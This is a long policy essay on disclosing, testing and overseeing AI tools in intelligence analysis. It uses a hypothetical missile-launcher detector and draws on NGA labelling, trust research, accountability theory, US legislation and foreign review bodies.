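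NGA already distributes software-produced intelligence and labels it. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) frames every such product, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. He suggested that NGA was the first US intelligence agency to do this routinely. He wanted military commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know how a product was made so that they could judge the risk and ask questions.

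The label includes a matrix that shows which steps a machine carried out. Whitworth mentioned two steps, exploitation (interpreting the image) and dissemination. If software only distributed the railway-yard report, an analyst may have identified the launchers, but if it also interpreted the image, perhaps nobody has looked at the four shapes. "AI-assisted" could describe either case, and the policymaker would want to know which one happened.

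Whitworth also described the labelled products as "100 percent machine-generated", which is hard to reconcile with a matrix that separates the steps. NGA told Breaking Defense that it couldn't release the template or its full text, so outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy. Whitworth didn't mention an error rate, but he did say that a person may need to double-check the model in work such as targeting, navigation safety and warning, which would surely include a report of newly arrived missile launchers.

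NGA has also begun something similar to the accreditation that Hughes and colleagues proposed for Britain. They wanted a national programme to set minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, along with a record of known biases. Each organisation would then approve a system for a particular problem. NGA launched a pilot programme in September 2024 to accredit models that analyse imagery and other geospatial data. Whitworth (2025) announced in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that NGA had accredited two models. NGA's targeting programme, Maven, uses one, and another intelligence agency developed the other. He also said that NGA receives millions of detections a day, so people can't check them all.

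According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates how developers built and tested a model. That helps an agency choose a detector, but a policymaker can't infer from it how often the detector is right about railway yards in snow. The word "accredited" might even do harm in a report, since the West Point cadets changed their answers more readily for an adviser described as well tested, even though it was no more reliable. A report that mentions accreditation should therefore also give an error rate for the kind of scene it covers.

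### What disclosure does to trust

If an agency discloses that it used AI, readers may discount sound work. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people who disclosed using AI lost others' trust. The research comprised 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In one, students trusted a teacher who admitted to grading a test with AI less than one who used a human assistant or said nothing. Rewording the disclosure or making it mandatory didn't prevent the loss of trust, which was smaller but still present among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

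Glessmer (2025), an academic blogger, quotes a finding from the same research that people trusted an AI that did a task by itself more than a person who did the same task and disclosed using AI. If policymakers reacted this way, they would trust an unchecked report more than one in which an analyst had reviewed the detector's work.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a belief that using AI isn't a legitimate way to do the work. A later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust*, found that disclosure made AI users seem less typical, committed and authentic. These are judgements about the person, not the correctness of the work. In a study described in *LLM or Human* (2026), readers trusted a text's quality just as much when they knew its writer had used AI, but considered the writer less qualified.

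Other experiments suggest that the effect is more limited. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative sample of British adults and found that an AI label made an article seem less accurate but had little other effect. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) found that only some kinds of disclosure in news writing lowered readers' trust. Readers of intelligence may also react differently from students or newspaper readers, since they are used to warnings about sources.

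Saying nothing about the AI has its own risks. The University of Arizona reports that people seem to lose even more trust when someone else later exposes its use. Silence can also hide a weak link in the evidence. The 2004 Butler Review, cited by Hughes and colleagues, found that several key British judgements before the Iraq war didn't properly reflect the limitations of the underlying intelligence. Those failures had nothing to do with AI, but a report would repeat the mistake if it relied on a detector that is usually wrong and stated flatly that launchers had arrived.

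If an agency mentions AI only when its use passes some threshold, policymakers might also assume that a report without a notice was produced without AI or is more reliable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research showing that when only some items carry a warning, people find the unlabelled ones more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. The agency should explain that neither assumption is necessarily true, but the research suggests that some readers will still draw the wrong conclusion.

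Lower trust is sometimes warranted, such as when only 27% of a detector's flags are right. But a label that discloses only the use of AI could lower trust by the same amount for a detector whose flags are right 95% of the time, whereas an error rate lets the policymaker tell the two detectors apart.

### One caveat in three versions

These versions of a caveat all describe the detector's finding in the railway yard. They apply if the photograph isn't clear enough for the analyst to identify the shapes herself.

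| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Too vague | This assessment uses AI-assisted analysis, which may contain errors. |
| Too technical | Detector class: launcher. Score 0.90, recall 0.90, false positive rate 0.05, base rate 0.02, precision 0.27. No snow in validation set. |
| Adequate | Software identified the four covered shapes as missile launchers, but analysts cannot confirm this from the photograph. In similar searches, about one in four of the software's reports was right, and nobody has tested it in snow. Together with an intercepted call, its report makes it likely that launchers have arrived, assuming the officers were not discussing tanker wagons. We have low confidence in this judgement. Without the software's report, we would consider an arrival very unlikely. |

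The first caveat would be true of almost any report that used AI. The policymaker can't tell from it what the AI did or whether an error would matter, and so can only respond by trusting the whole assessment a little less.

The second contains the most important number, the precision of 0.27, but puts it after two figures of 0.90. A busy reader could easily conclude that there is a 90% chance of launchers. It also includes the warning about snow, but readers need to know what a validation set is to understand it.

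The third gives the error rate in ordinary language and shows how much the judgement depends on the software. It names the other evidence and the assumption that connects the two. It puts likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as Directive 203 requires. It omits the detector's score, which a policymaker could mistake for a probability, and leaves the technical measures for an annex. If only one sentence fits, the analyst should probably keep the one about how often the software is right.

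This caveat would also have to change with the evidence. If a second photograph showed wheels typical of tanker wagons, the analyst would need to revise the judgement, and a standard paragraph pasted from the previous report would mislead the reader.

### What is owed to someone who delegates

Martin's account of intelligence as delegation, published in the CIA's journal in September 2026, offers a way to decide what belongs in such a caveat. According to Martin, decision-makers delegate both "their senses and sense-making". This could support telling them very little, because people delegate a task so that they don't have to follow every step, and a policymaker doesn't normally ask which camera took a photograph.

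But policymakers can't weigh the risk of acting if they don't know how weak the evidence is. That is a reason to give them the detector's error rate, so they can take into account that three in four such reports are wrong. The heatmap can be left out, because they could do very little with a picture of the pixels that influenced the score.

Martin's distinction also applies to language models. A detector mainly extends the service's senses, although labelling a shape a launcher already involves interpretation. A language model that suggests why the launchers have arrived takes part in sense-making, where the British officials had least confidence in AI. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and analysts may give them too much weight. A policymaker who asks for an analyst's view of an enemy's intentions should therefore be told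 if a model first proposed it, even if every fact in the report is correct. The test of removing the AI's output works poorly here because the analyst can't easily tell what she would have concluded without the model's suggestion.

An intelligence service's record with older methods is a weak reason to leave its use of AI unexplained, though a sceptic might argue that readers have always trusted services on their record without having new tools explained to them. If a detector now screens each photograph first, decades of good work by imagery analysts are poor evidence of how often the detector is wrong. Once an agency has a comparable record for AI-assisted judgements, it could reasonably tell policymakers less. Hughes and colleagues expect policymakers to want less assurance as they become more familiar with AI, but familiarity doesn't make a tool more accurate.

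Policymakers also need someone to question. The officials in the British exercise considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room, and Whitworth wanted NGA's readers to be able to ask about machine-made products. If nobody worked on a report, the agency should name a person who can answer for it. That person needs to know how the detector performs on railway yards in snow.

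## Why do explanations of single outputs fall short of accountability?

Policymakers can question a person named as answerable for a machine-made report, but accountability also requires someone who can judge the answers and act on them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an agency, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, but Bovens considers their possibility essential, because without it the actor is only providing information. He doesn't count transparency as accountability, since an agency can publish documents that no forum examines.

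Accountability requires the actor to justify its conduct, but a heatmap describes a calculation inside a network. In the railway-yard case, the conduct consists of people's decisions to buy the detector, set its threshold, use it in winter and rely on it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that fielding an opaque system instead of one that people can interpret is also a decision. *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) rejects the idea that black-box software makes critical decisions inscrutable and argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. On either view, an agency can't excuse a bad decision by saying that nobody understands the detector.

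If a government moved troops and the launchers turned out to be tanker wagons, a forum would want to ask:

- Who authorised the use of the detector for this purpose?
- Does it work on scenes like this one?
- Where, and on whom, does it make its mistakes?
- Who set the score above which it reports a launcher?
- What had changed since the last test?
- Who answers for the result?

### What one explanation leaves out

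A local explanation needs an output to explain. In the earlier search, the detector missed 20 of the 200 launchers. Because it produced no detections for them, nobody would think of asking for a heatmap of those scenes.

Some faults appear only when someone compares many cases. Suppose a classifier that identifies speakers makes more mistakes with one dialect than with others. The explanation for each output might highlight the same features of the voice and look normal. Kroll and colleagues argue that if individuals can check only the decisions made about them, they can't discover whether a rule discriminates. Individuals also have no reason to report when a departure from the rule benefits them.

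A heatmap explains a score but not the threshold the agency applies to it. Suppose a lower threshold would have found 190 launchers instead of 180 but raised false alarms from 490 to 1,500. Someone has to decide whether each extra launcher is worth about 100 extra false alarms, and the heatmap would be the same either way. Kroll and colleagues warn lawmakers against leaving such choices to developers, because the software applies the choice to everyone, the developer probably knows little about the policy, and the political process is unlikely to hold the developer accountable.

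An explanation of an old output is also poor evidence about an updated detector. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* notes that tiny changes in the training data, or even in the order of the data, can affect what a model learns. Predicting the finished model from the data is practically impossible, so the agency has to test each new version.

### What 300 checked cases can show

Reading more explanations wouldn't reveal the error rate. Suppose inspectors look at 300 heatmaps, all highlighting vehicle-shaped objects. If heatmaps look equally sensible for right and wrong detections, the inspectors would see the same thing whether the detector was wrong 1% or 50% of the time. In the X-ray study, heatmaps were close to useless for telling right findings from wrong ones at the hospital where the networks were trained. To find the error rate, the inspectors need to know what was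 actually in the photographs.

Now suppose they choose 300 of a tool's outputs at random, establish the truth independently and find no mistakes. If the tool's true error rate is p, each output has a probability of 1 − p of being correct, so the probability that all 300 are correct is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the tool's error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 outputs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At higher error rates, the chance would be even smaller. Inspectors who find no errors in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

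For other sample sizes, they can set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take the natural logarithm of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3. So:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it applies only to a sample without mistakes. If the inspectors found one mistake in 300, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%, and they would need about 475 cases with no more than one mistake to get it back below 1%.

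The result also depends on what the inspectors sample. The detector left 9,330 scenes unflagged, 20 of which contained launchers. A random sample of 300 unflagged scenes has about a 52% chance of including none of the 20. If it included none, the inspectors could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unflagged scenes contain a launcher. But 1% of 9,330 is 93, and a detector that found 180 launchers and missed 93 would have missed about a third of them. The sample therefore wouldn't rule out a very poor detector. To learn how often the detector misses launchers, the inspectors would have to test it on scenes they already know contain them.

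An agency would need a separate sample for each setting, so ten settings would take 3,000 checked cases, and it would need new samples after a major update. The samples must also be random, so the agency can't substitute cases its analysts have already checked, because analysts tend to follow up the outputs that seem important or suspicious.

### Who should answer?

An error rate doesn't show who is responsible for the error. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the scholar Olsen, who says accountability includes "assigning causality and responsibility" as well as establishing facts. Those responsible for the false launchers could include the people who chose the satellite image, the vendor who trained the detector on desert airfields, the engineer who set the threshold, the official who approved the tool, and the analyst and reviewer who accepted its output.

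Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways in which a forum can deal with it:

- It can hold the organisation responsible as a single body.
- It can question the person at the top, who then questions subordinates.
- It can hold any member responsible for what the whole organisation did.
- It can judge each person by their own contribution.

Bovens thinks holding any member responsible is fair only in special cases, such as a small cabinet. He considers judging people by their individual contributions the most morally appropriate approach, but finding out who did what takes much more work. A forum could combine two of the approaches by first questioning a named senior official and then using the agency's records to judge individuals.

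This would matter to the analyst because US rules hold her accountable for analysis that draws on AI. She should answer for ignoring an error rate she had seen, but it would be unfair to blame her for a threshold nobody had told her about. If a vendor set the threshold, the agency should still answer for accepting it, and its contract with the vendor should give investigators access to the vendor's records.

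### The evidence file

An agency could keep these records in one file for each tool and use:

| Record | What it should contain | Example for the launcher detector |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and authority | approved uses, legal basis, who approved them | approved for airfields, no decision on railway yards |
| Test results | error rates and number of cases for each setting or group | 1,400 desert images, none with snow |
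| Change history | versions, training data, thresholds, reasons for changes | threshold lowered in March, no new test |
| Decision and override log | outputs, whether analysts accepted them, later outcomes | four boxes accepted, later found to be wagons |
| Incidents | errors, misuse, complaints, what the agency did about them | two earlier reports of wagons labelled as launchers |
| Waivers | requirements set aside, reasons, expiry dates | winter test postponed until May |
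| Named official | who can approve, restrict or withdraw the tool | head of the imagery programme |

From the example entries, a forum could see that the agency had received two warnings and still postponed the winter test, and could ask the named official why the detector remained in use. The override log is useful even before anyone knows whether a particular detection was right. If analysts accepted 95% of the flags in a search where only 27% were likely to be right, they were relying on the detector too much.

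US rules already require parts of such a file. ODNI's Directive 505, which also contains the audit and registry duties, requires each agency to have a process for deciding whether a tool suits its intended use. Agencies must keep an inventory of their restricted uses of AI and of waivers. They must also have procedures for reporting misuse, anonymously where appropriate, and for identifying who is accountable for inaccurate outputs. Each agency head must name, in writing, a chief AI officer who oversees the agency's AI until it is removed from use. But the directive doesn't mention override logs, and it doesn't require agencies to keep separate test results for each setting or to bring the records together.

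Documentation for overseers is an older idea. ODNI's 2020 ethics framework calls for records of a tool's intended use, design, limitations, data and changes. When the framework was released, ODNI's civil liberties chief, Ben Huebner, said lawyers, inspectors general and privacy officers could use these records to check whether agencies were following the framework, according to C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet.

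A forum also needs to know that nobody rewrote the file after the mistake. Kroll and colleagues propose, among other tools, a cryptographic commitment. Before using the detector, the agency would combine its code, learned weights and threshold with a secret random number, and run them through a function that produces a short string of characters. Any change to the input would produce a different string. The agency would give the string to an inspector, who couldn't reconstruct the detector from it. After a dispute, the agency would hand over the detector and the random number, and the inspector would repeat the calculation. If the strings matched, the detector would be the version the agency had committed to using. The inspector could then run it on the stored photograph and check whether it produced the same four boxes.

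Kroll and colleagues use such methods to show that an agency applied the same announced rules in every case, which they call procedural regularity. The agency can show this while keeping its software secret from the public, but the methods don't show that the rules were good. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, adds that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes because the causes often lie outside the code. For example, an agency might have trained its speaker classifier mostly on one community's calls because it had always collected more of them. A commitment would preserve that classifier along with its bias.

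### Aren't human analysts opaque too?

Agencies have never kept such a file on a human analyst, and nobody can inspect her reasoning directly. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics may hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. People often misunderstand their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer, for instance, may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that psychologists have suggested people demand more explanation from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions.

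A similar argument comes from medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. The philosopher Alex John London concludes from such gaps in medical knowledge that an AI system's accuracy, supported by empirical evidence, matters most. *“Just” accuracy?* accepts much of London's description of medicine but argues that procedural fairness also requires explanation when AI helps allocate medical resources. That argument applies to intelligence tools that identify a person, such as the speaker in a recording, but has little force for a detector that counts launchers.

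These arguments are persuasive against requiring every analyst to be able to see inside the detector. But they don't count against the evidence file, which consists mostly of test results and records of human decisions. Anyone who thinks tested performance is enough should want to know who tested the detector, which version they tested and on what images. Zerilli and colleagues themselves support a right to explanation. They want explanations of automated decisions to resemble the reasons people give one another, rather than technical accounts of how the system works internally.

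Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects the argument that people are mistaken to want AI to be more transparent because opaque AI is already at least as transparent as a human decision-maker. Even if AI is that transparent, the conclusion seems doubtful in intelligence analysis. A forum can question an analyst, and her agency can retrain or dismiss her. Her bad habits affect mainly her own reports, whereas a detector can repeat the same mistake in every snowy scene it processes. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also argues that some situations justify higher standards of transparency for algorithms than for people.

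An AI detector is in some ways easier to examine than a human analyst. Inspectors can run a detector a thousand times on slightly different photographs, but an analyst would get tired and remember the earlier ones. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) includes reproducibility and freedom from social pressure among AI's strengths as a source of explanations. It would therefore be reasonable to test a detector more than an analyst, and to ask the analyst for more discussion.

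### When the truth arrives late or never

Tested performance can replace explanation only if someone eventually learns the right answers. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend statistical evidence for problems with clearly defined outcomes, where people can accept waiting for some failures and counting them.

Some intelligence tools fit this description. A linguist can check a machine translation the same day. An agency could park its own launchers and tanker wagons under tarpaulins in the snow and photograph them from above. But it can't stage a foreign leader's intentions, and decades may pass before anyone learns what they were. A warning can also change the outcome. If a government moves troops after a report of a planned attack and no attack follows, nobody may ever know whether the report was wrong or the troops deterred the attack.

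The rule of three is much weaker when inspectors can't establish whether some judgements were correct. Suppose they choose 300 AI-assisted judgements at random but can establish the truth for only 200, all of which were correct. By the rule, the error rate for the kind of judgement they can check is below about 1.5%. But the other 100 could all be wrong, so as many as a third of all the judgements might be mistaken. The inspectors can't assume that the unresolved cases resemble the others, since a successful deception is one reason a case might remain unresolved.

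Historical cases can fill only part of the gap. An agency could give a language model the reporting from an old crisis and compare its judgement with what happened. However, if the model's training data includes the outcome, the model may reproduce it from that data rather than infer it from the reporting.

Explanation matters more where nobody can measure outcomes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider explanation suitable for problems with unclear objectives and possibly faulty inputs, which describes much of intelligence analysis. Huebner said that if a senior policymaker asks "How do we know that?", a briefer can't answer that the algorithm says so. The answer has to come from the evidence and assumptions behind the judgement, and someone must be able to defend it under questioning.

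### Reconstructing one contested decision

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also point out that statistics can't assign blame or innocence in a particular case. Suppose a classifier names a man as the speaker in an intercepted call and an agency puts him on a watchlist. He says it isn't his voice. Even if 95% of such identifications are right, his could be among the 5% that are wrong.

A local explanation can help here. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what were the main factors in the decision, would changing one of them have changed the result, and why did similar cases turn out differently? Investigators could remove the background noise from the recording and run the classifier again. They could also test it on a different man's voice recorded over the same telephone line. If the score fell from 0.9 to 0.3 without the noise,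 and the other man also scored 0.9 on that line, the classifier had probably recognised the line rather than the voice. The agency could then no longer use the score as evidence that the man on the watchlist was the speaker, though he might still be.

The investigators can do this only if the agency has kept the original recording, the exact version of the classifier, its settings and the voice samples used for comparison. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that people can usually explain a decision after making it, whereas developers have to design an AI system to store the information needed to explain its decisions. Deleting data saves space and protects privacy, so the agency has to weigh the man's ability to challenge the decision against the harm of keeping recordings of people who may have done nothing wrong.

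Agencies don't need to reconstruct every output in this way. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, people generally owe an explanation when their decision affects someone else, there is some value in knowing whether it was wrong, and there is reason to suspect a mistake. The watchlist case meets all three conditions, while most of the millions of routine detections do not. If the telephone line did cause the mistake, the investigators should use the decision log to find everyone else the same version identified from calls on similar lines.

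## What can legislators, overseers and the public be shown?

The man on the watchlist will probably never see the evidence file on the classifier that named him, because most of it would be secret. Somebody else has to read it for him. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, examines who could do this in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). The outer box is the secrecy around national security decisions, and inside it is an AI model whose users, and often its programmers, can't tell why it made a recommendation. Deeks warns in a Just Security summary of her argument, also titled *The Double Black Box*, that outsiders will struggle to check decisions that the people making them don't fully understand.

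### How secrecy and opacity combine

In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an extract from the book, Deeks explains how AI adds to the older problem of secrecy. An agency's lawyer can ask an official what he considered, but will find it much harder to learn which factors affected an algorithm's output. If a contractor trained the tool, the lawyer may not be able to find out whether some of the training data came from searches that needed a warrant. Engineers, who may have no legal training, choose which outcomes the tool should favour. Deeks recalls that ODNI once misunderstood how certain NSA surveillance tools worked, although they didn't use machine learning, and described them incorrectly to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which approves such surveillance in secret.

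The inner box is less of an obstacle than the metaphor suggests, because an inspector can measure the launcher detector's error rate without understanding the network. Secrecy rules determine whether he gets the detector and suitable photographs, so the outer box is the bigger obstacle for a tool like this. At a panel on the book in September 2025, Martin Lederman of Georgetown University questioned whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that agencies already use, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. Deeks's argument is stronger for a language model that helps judge an enemy's intentions, because inspectors often have no known answers to test it against.

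### Who can act for the public?

Deeks calls those who check secret decisions on the public's behalf "surrogates". The traditional ones are Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. She adds foreign allies, states and cities, and technology companies, because they have information or infrastructure that the government needs and are often committed to keeping secrets.

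Allies may be the most useful of these additions for intelligence analysis. If the United States wants an ally to move troops because of the launcher report, the ally's intelligence service can ask how often the detector is right, and the ally can refuse to act until it gets an answer. But an ally will ask only about what affects its own interests, and it has little reason to care whether a speaker classifier misidentifies Americans.

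Technology companies look less promising. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) points out that they push for AI in national security and warn against regulation, and cites Deeks's own concern that they might misrepresent how reliable their systems are. At the September panel, Deeks said she had become more pessimistic about companies since she started writing. Lederman was pessimistic about government lawyers, arguing that under President Trump, intelligence officials have to give the president what he wants or lose their jobs.

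*Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) describes a lecture in which Deeks said of these surrogates, "None of them is perfect, none provides comprehensive oversight." She relies mainly on Congress and proposes a statute, modelled on the one for covert action, that would require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI. She also suggests regular reports to Congress and a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff.

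Patel thinks reporting would be an improvement but doubts that the covert action model fits. A covert action is a single event that somebody can report, whereas an AI system may run all day and produce thousands of outputs. Congress would have to decide which outputs it wants to hear about, and it would need people who could evaluate what it received.

### What Congress can ask for

The law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but the committees depend on the executive for information. Deeks describes congressional staffing as thin and short of expertise. The CIA alone reported more than 300 AI projects in one year, and a staff member who spent one working day on each would need more than a year to cover them all.

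The intelligence provisions of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) make some of this information easier to request. Section 6602, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025), requires the head of each agency to track and evaluate how well its AI performs, including whether it is effective, fair and lawful. It doesn't require anyone to send the results to Congress, but the evaluations should now exist, so an agency can't easily tell a committee that it has none. The section also calls for model contract terms on rights to technical data, which could help agencies get records from their vendors.

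The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the committee approved by 14 votes to 3, would go further. Section 705 would make the Director of National Intelligence report to both committees on any novel use of AI that an agency is considering for the following year. The first report would be due 90 days after enactment, and the others every 180 days until October 2032. A use counts as novel if it meets any of these conditions:

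- the capability is not yet in the agency's inventory of AI uses;
- the use breaks a restriction in that inventory;
- executive-branch policy classes the use as high-impact.

For each novel use, the committees would learn the risks and advantages, the tests already done, the tests still needed and whether there is money for them.

Suppose an agency wants to move the launcher detector from airfields to railway yards. If its inventory limits the detector to "airfields only", the move breaks a restriction, so the Director has to report it, along with the missing winter test. If the inventory entry is "object detection in imagery", the move isn't novel unless policy classes it as high-impact. The agency can therefore influence how much Congress hears by writing its inventory more broadly or narrowly. Section 705 also doesn't require a new report if the detector's error rate gets worse for a use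 already in the inventory.

Other sections cover the use of AI in lethal targeting. The Director would have to review that use and report on which tools the agencies use, how much autonomy the tools have, whether a person must check the output, and how users learn about a tool's limits. Labels on AI output would have to name the system, the task it performed and a person who can answer questions about it. Such a label would be much more useful than "AI-assisted", but the railway-yard report would need one only if the report could reasonably inform a lethal strike.

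The bill would also create a process for tracking AI incidents, which it defines as compromises to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. That definition would cover a hacked detector but probably not one that mistakes wagons for launchers. None of these sections expressly requires an agency to give Congress an error rate. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) adds that the bill would write Directive 203 into law, so a future Director couldn't simply withdraw its tradecraft standards.

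The House committee approved its own version on 20 July, in a closed session. According to the House Intelligence Committee (2026), it would increase funding for advanced AI models, designate a chief AI officer for the IC and prohibit agencies from concealing financial information from the committees. Spending records could help staff find tools they had not been told about. The House committee has also published a review of the 9/11 Commission's report. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* estimates that about a tenth of the review's 56 pages concerns AI.

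### Inspectors general and the privacy board

Inspectors general audit agencies from the inside and can read classified records. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (December 2024) examined the department's progress on the AI requirements of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023. The department was primarily responsible for 2 of the 13 requirements and had met one. It couldn't meet most of the other 11 until the Director of National Intelligence acted.

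The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found the same bottleneck at the FBI and at the intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Ten of the 15 provisions it listed had to wait for ODNI. The DEA office had completed four of the other five, and the FBI had completed three. One of those five was a report to Congress on the agencies' own AI efforts, due in June 2023.

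Congress learned from these audits that ODNI was holding up the agencies. ODNI issued Directive 505 the month after the Energy audit. But the figures in both audits count completed duties. An agency could have completed every duty and still used a detector whose flags were wrong three times out of four. To find such errors, auditors would have to ask for test results and check a sample of outputs themselves.

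The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) could do this kind of work for some programmes. It is an independent body within the executive branch, and its members can see classified information. Its mandate covers counterterrorism, so it could examine the speaker classifier if the watchlist is for terrorism suspects, but the missile launchers would be outside its remit. In January 2025, President Trump removed three of its members, including the computer scientist Edward Felten. That left one member, too few for the quorum the board needs to formally approve new reviews. Patel notes that the board did issue a report in 2025 on facial recognition at airports, but she thinks it would need a much wider mission and more resources to oversee national security AI in general.

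### Review bodies in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, oversees how public bodies use powers such as interception, hacking and the collection of bulk data. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 entitles the commissioner to see documents and access the agencies' systems. The act also set up a Technology Advisory Panel, whose experts advise the commissioner on how changing technology affects these powers and people's privacy. Because these powers define the commissioner's remit, it covers a classifier agencies run on intercepted calls, but probably not a detector they run on purchased satellite photographs.

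Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has a broader remit and can see almost everything the agencies hold except cabinet confidences. It has begun reviewing how the agencies use and govern AI, and NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) listed that work as still in progress in December 2025.

The CTIVD, the Dutch review committee that oversees the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD, has already published several reports on automated analysis. After a new intelligence law took effect in 2018, the committee monitored how the two services applied it. Its *Voortgangsrapportage III* included a spot check of automated data analysis, and its *Rapportage IV* covered the subject again.

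In CTIVD's *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens*, the committee examined the filters that the services apply to bulk interception. These filters resemble triage tools, since they determine which communications the services keep. The committee wanted to know how the filters worked and what they were worth. It identified three risks:

- The services used terms and definitions inconsistently.
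- For some of the data, the services were allowed to store only metadata, such as who called whom and when, but it was unclear whether they kept to this in practice.
- Several controls that would help the filters to work properly were missing.

The committee recommended more control over how the services process the data. It promised to monitor the changes and to investigate how the services choose what to search for. Nobody could have found these faults by asking why the filter kept one particular call. But the three risks concern rules and controls, so a reader can't learn from them how often the filters discard a call that an analyst needed.

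A report by the CTIVD (2021) examined how the AIVD and the MIVD selected automated tools for searching open sources, how their use of the tools differed, and how well these practices met legal rules on careful processing and on the reliability and accuracy of data. The AIVD links to the report and its appendices on its website (AIVD, *CTIVD-rapport NR 74 over Automated OSINT*, 2022). This suggests that an intelligence service can at least sometimes tell the public what kinds of tool it uses.

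Dutch reviewers have also examined bulk datasets, in which most of the data concerns people the services aren't investigating and never will. They found an increased risk that the data would be handled unlawfully or carelessly, and in some cases it had been. Many of the problems stemmed from technical management and weak internal control over who could access which data. The services responded by working on software that ends an analyst's access when the permission for a dataset expires, and by planning to log more activity on their systems. Since 2024, the committee's oversight of some powers in cyber investigations, including automated data analysis, has been binding.

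| Body | What it may inspect | Technical expertise | Publications on AI or automated analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | intelligence activities, largely through the executive | small staffs | bills and committee reports |
| US inspectors general | their own agency's records | some offices have data specialists | audits of compliance with AI laws |
| PCLOB | counterterrorism programmes | lost its computer scientist in 2025 | report on facial recognition at airports |
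| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | records and systems connected with investigatory powers | Technology Advisory Panel | annual reports, with sensitive passages removed |
| Canada's NSIRA | almost all agency information | in-house technologists | AI review in progress in December 2025 |
| Dutch CTIVD | the services' data and systems | reviews of the services' IT | reports on filters, open-source tools and data analysis |

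### What the public gets now

In the United States, the public can read ODNI's unclassified directives, the ethics principles and the bills before Congress. It also hears about AI in officials' speeches, which have rarely included an error rate.

Civilian agencies have to publish inventories of their AI uses, but the rules exempt national security systems. Patel notes that the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI publish inventories and privacy assessments for some of their AI. A member of the public can therefore look up certain tools that the FBI uses in ordinary police work but can't find a comparable list for the CIA. NSM-25, the memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced, required agencies to make annual inventories of high-impact systems but didn't provide for publishing them. Patel proposed that agencies declassify parts of these inventories or publish summaries. Either step would now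 need a new order or a statute.

An inventory also depends on what counts as AI. EPIC's comment to the PCLOB used a definition that includes simple automated processes and translation tools, and contrasted it with the narrower one in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Under a narrow definition, an agency could leave out a basic program that ranks intercepts by sender and length, even though that program determines which calls anyone hears.

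People can also request records under the Freedom of Information Act. EPIC did this with the same commission, which Congress had created to advise on AI. In 2019, a federal court ruled that the act applied to the commission, and EPIC obtained internal material, including a presentation on China's technology sector. But the commission only wrote recommendations and didn't run any intelligence tools. Agencies can withhold classified records, and the CIA doesn't have to search many of its operational files. Deeks points out that the act doesn't apply to contractors.

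Court opinions are a more encouraging precedent. Congress required the government to review important FISC opinions for declassification, and the public has since learned how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules. Patel concludes that agencies could probably release more about AI than people assume.

### Which reasons for secrecy hold up?

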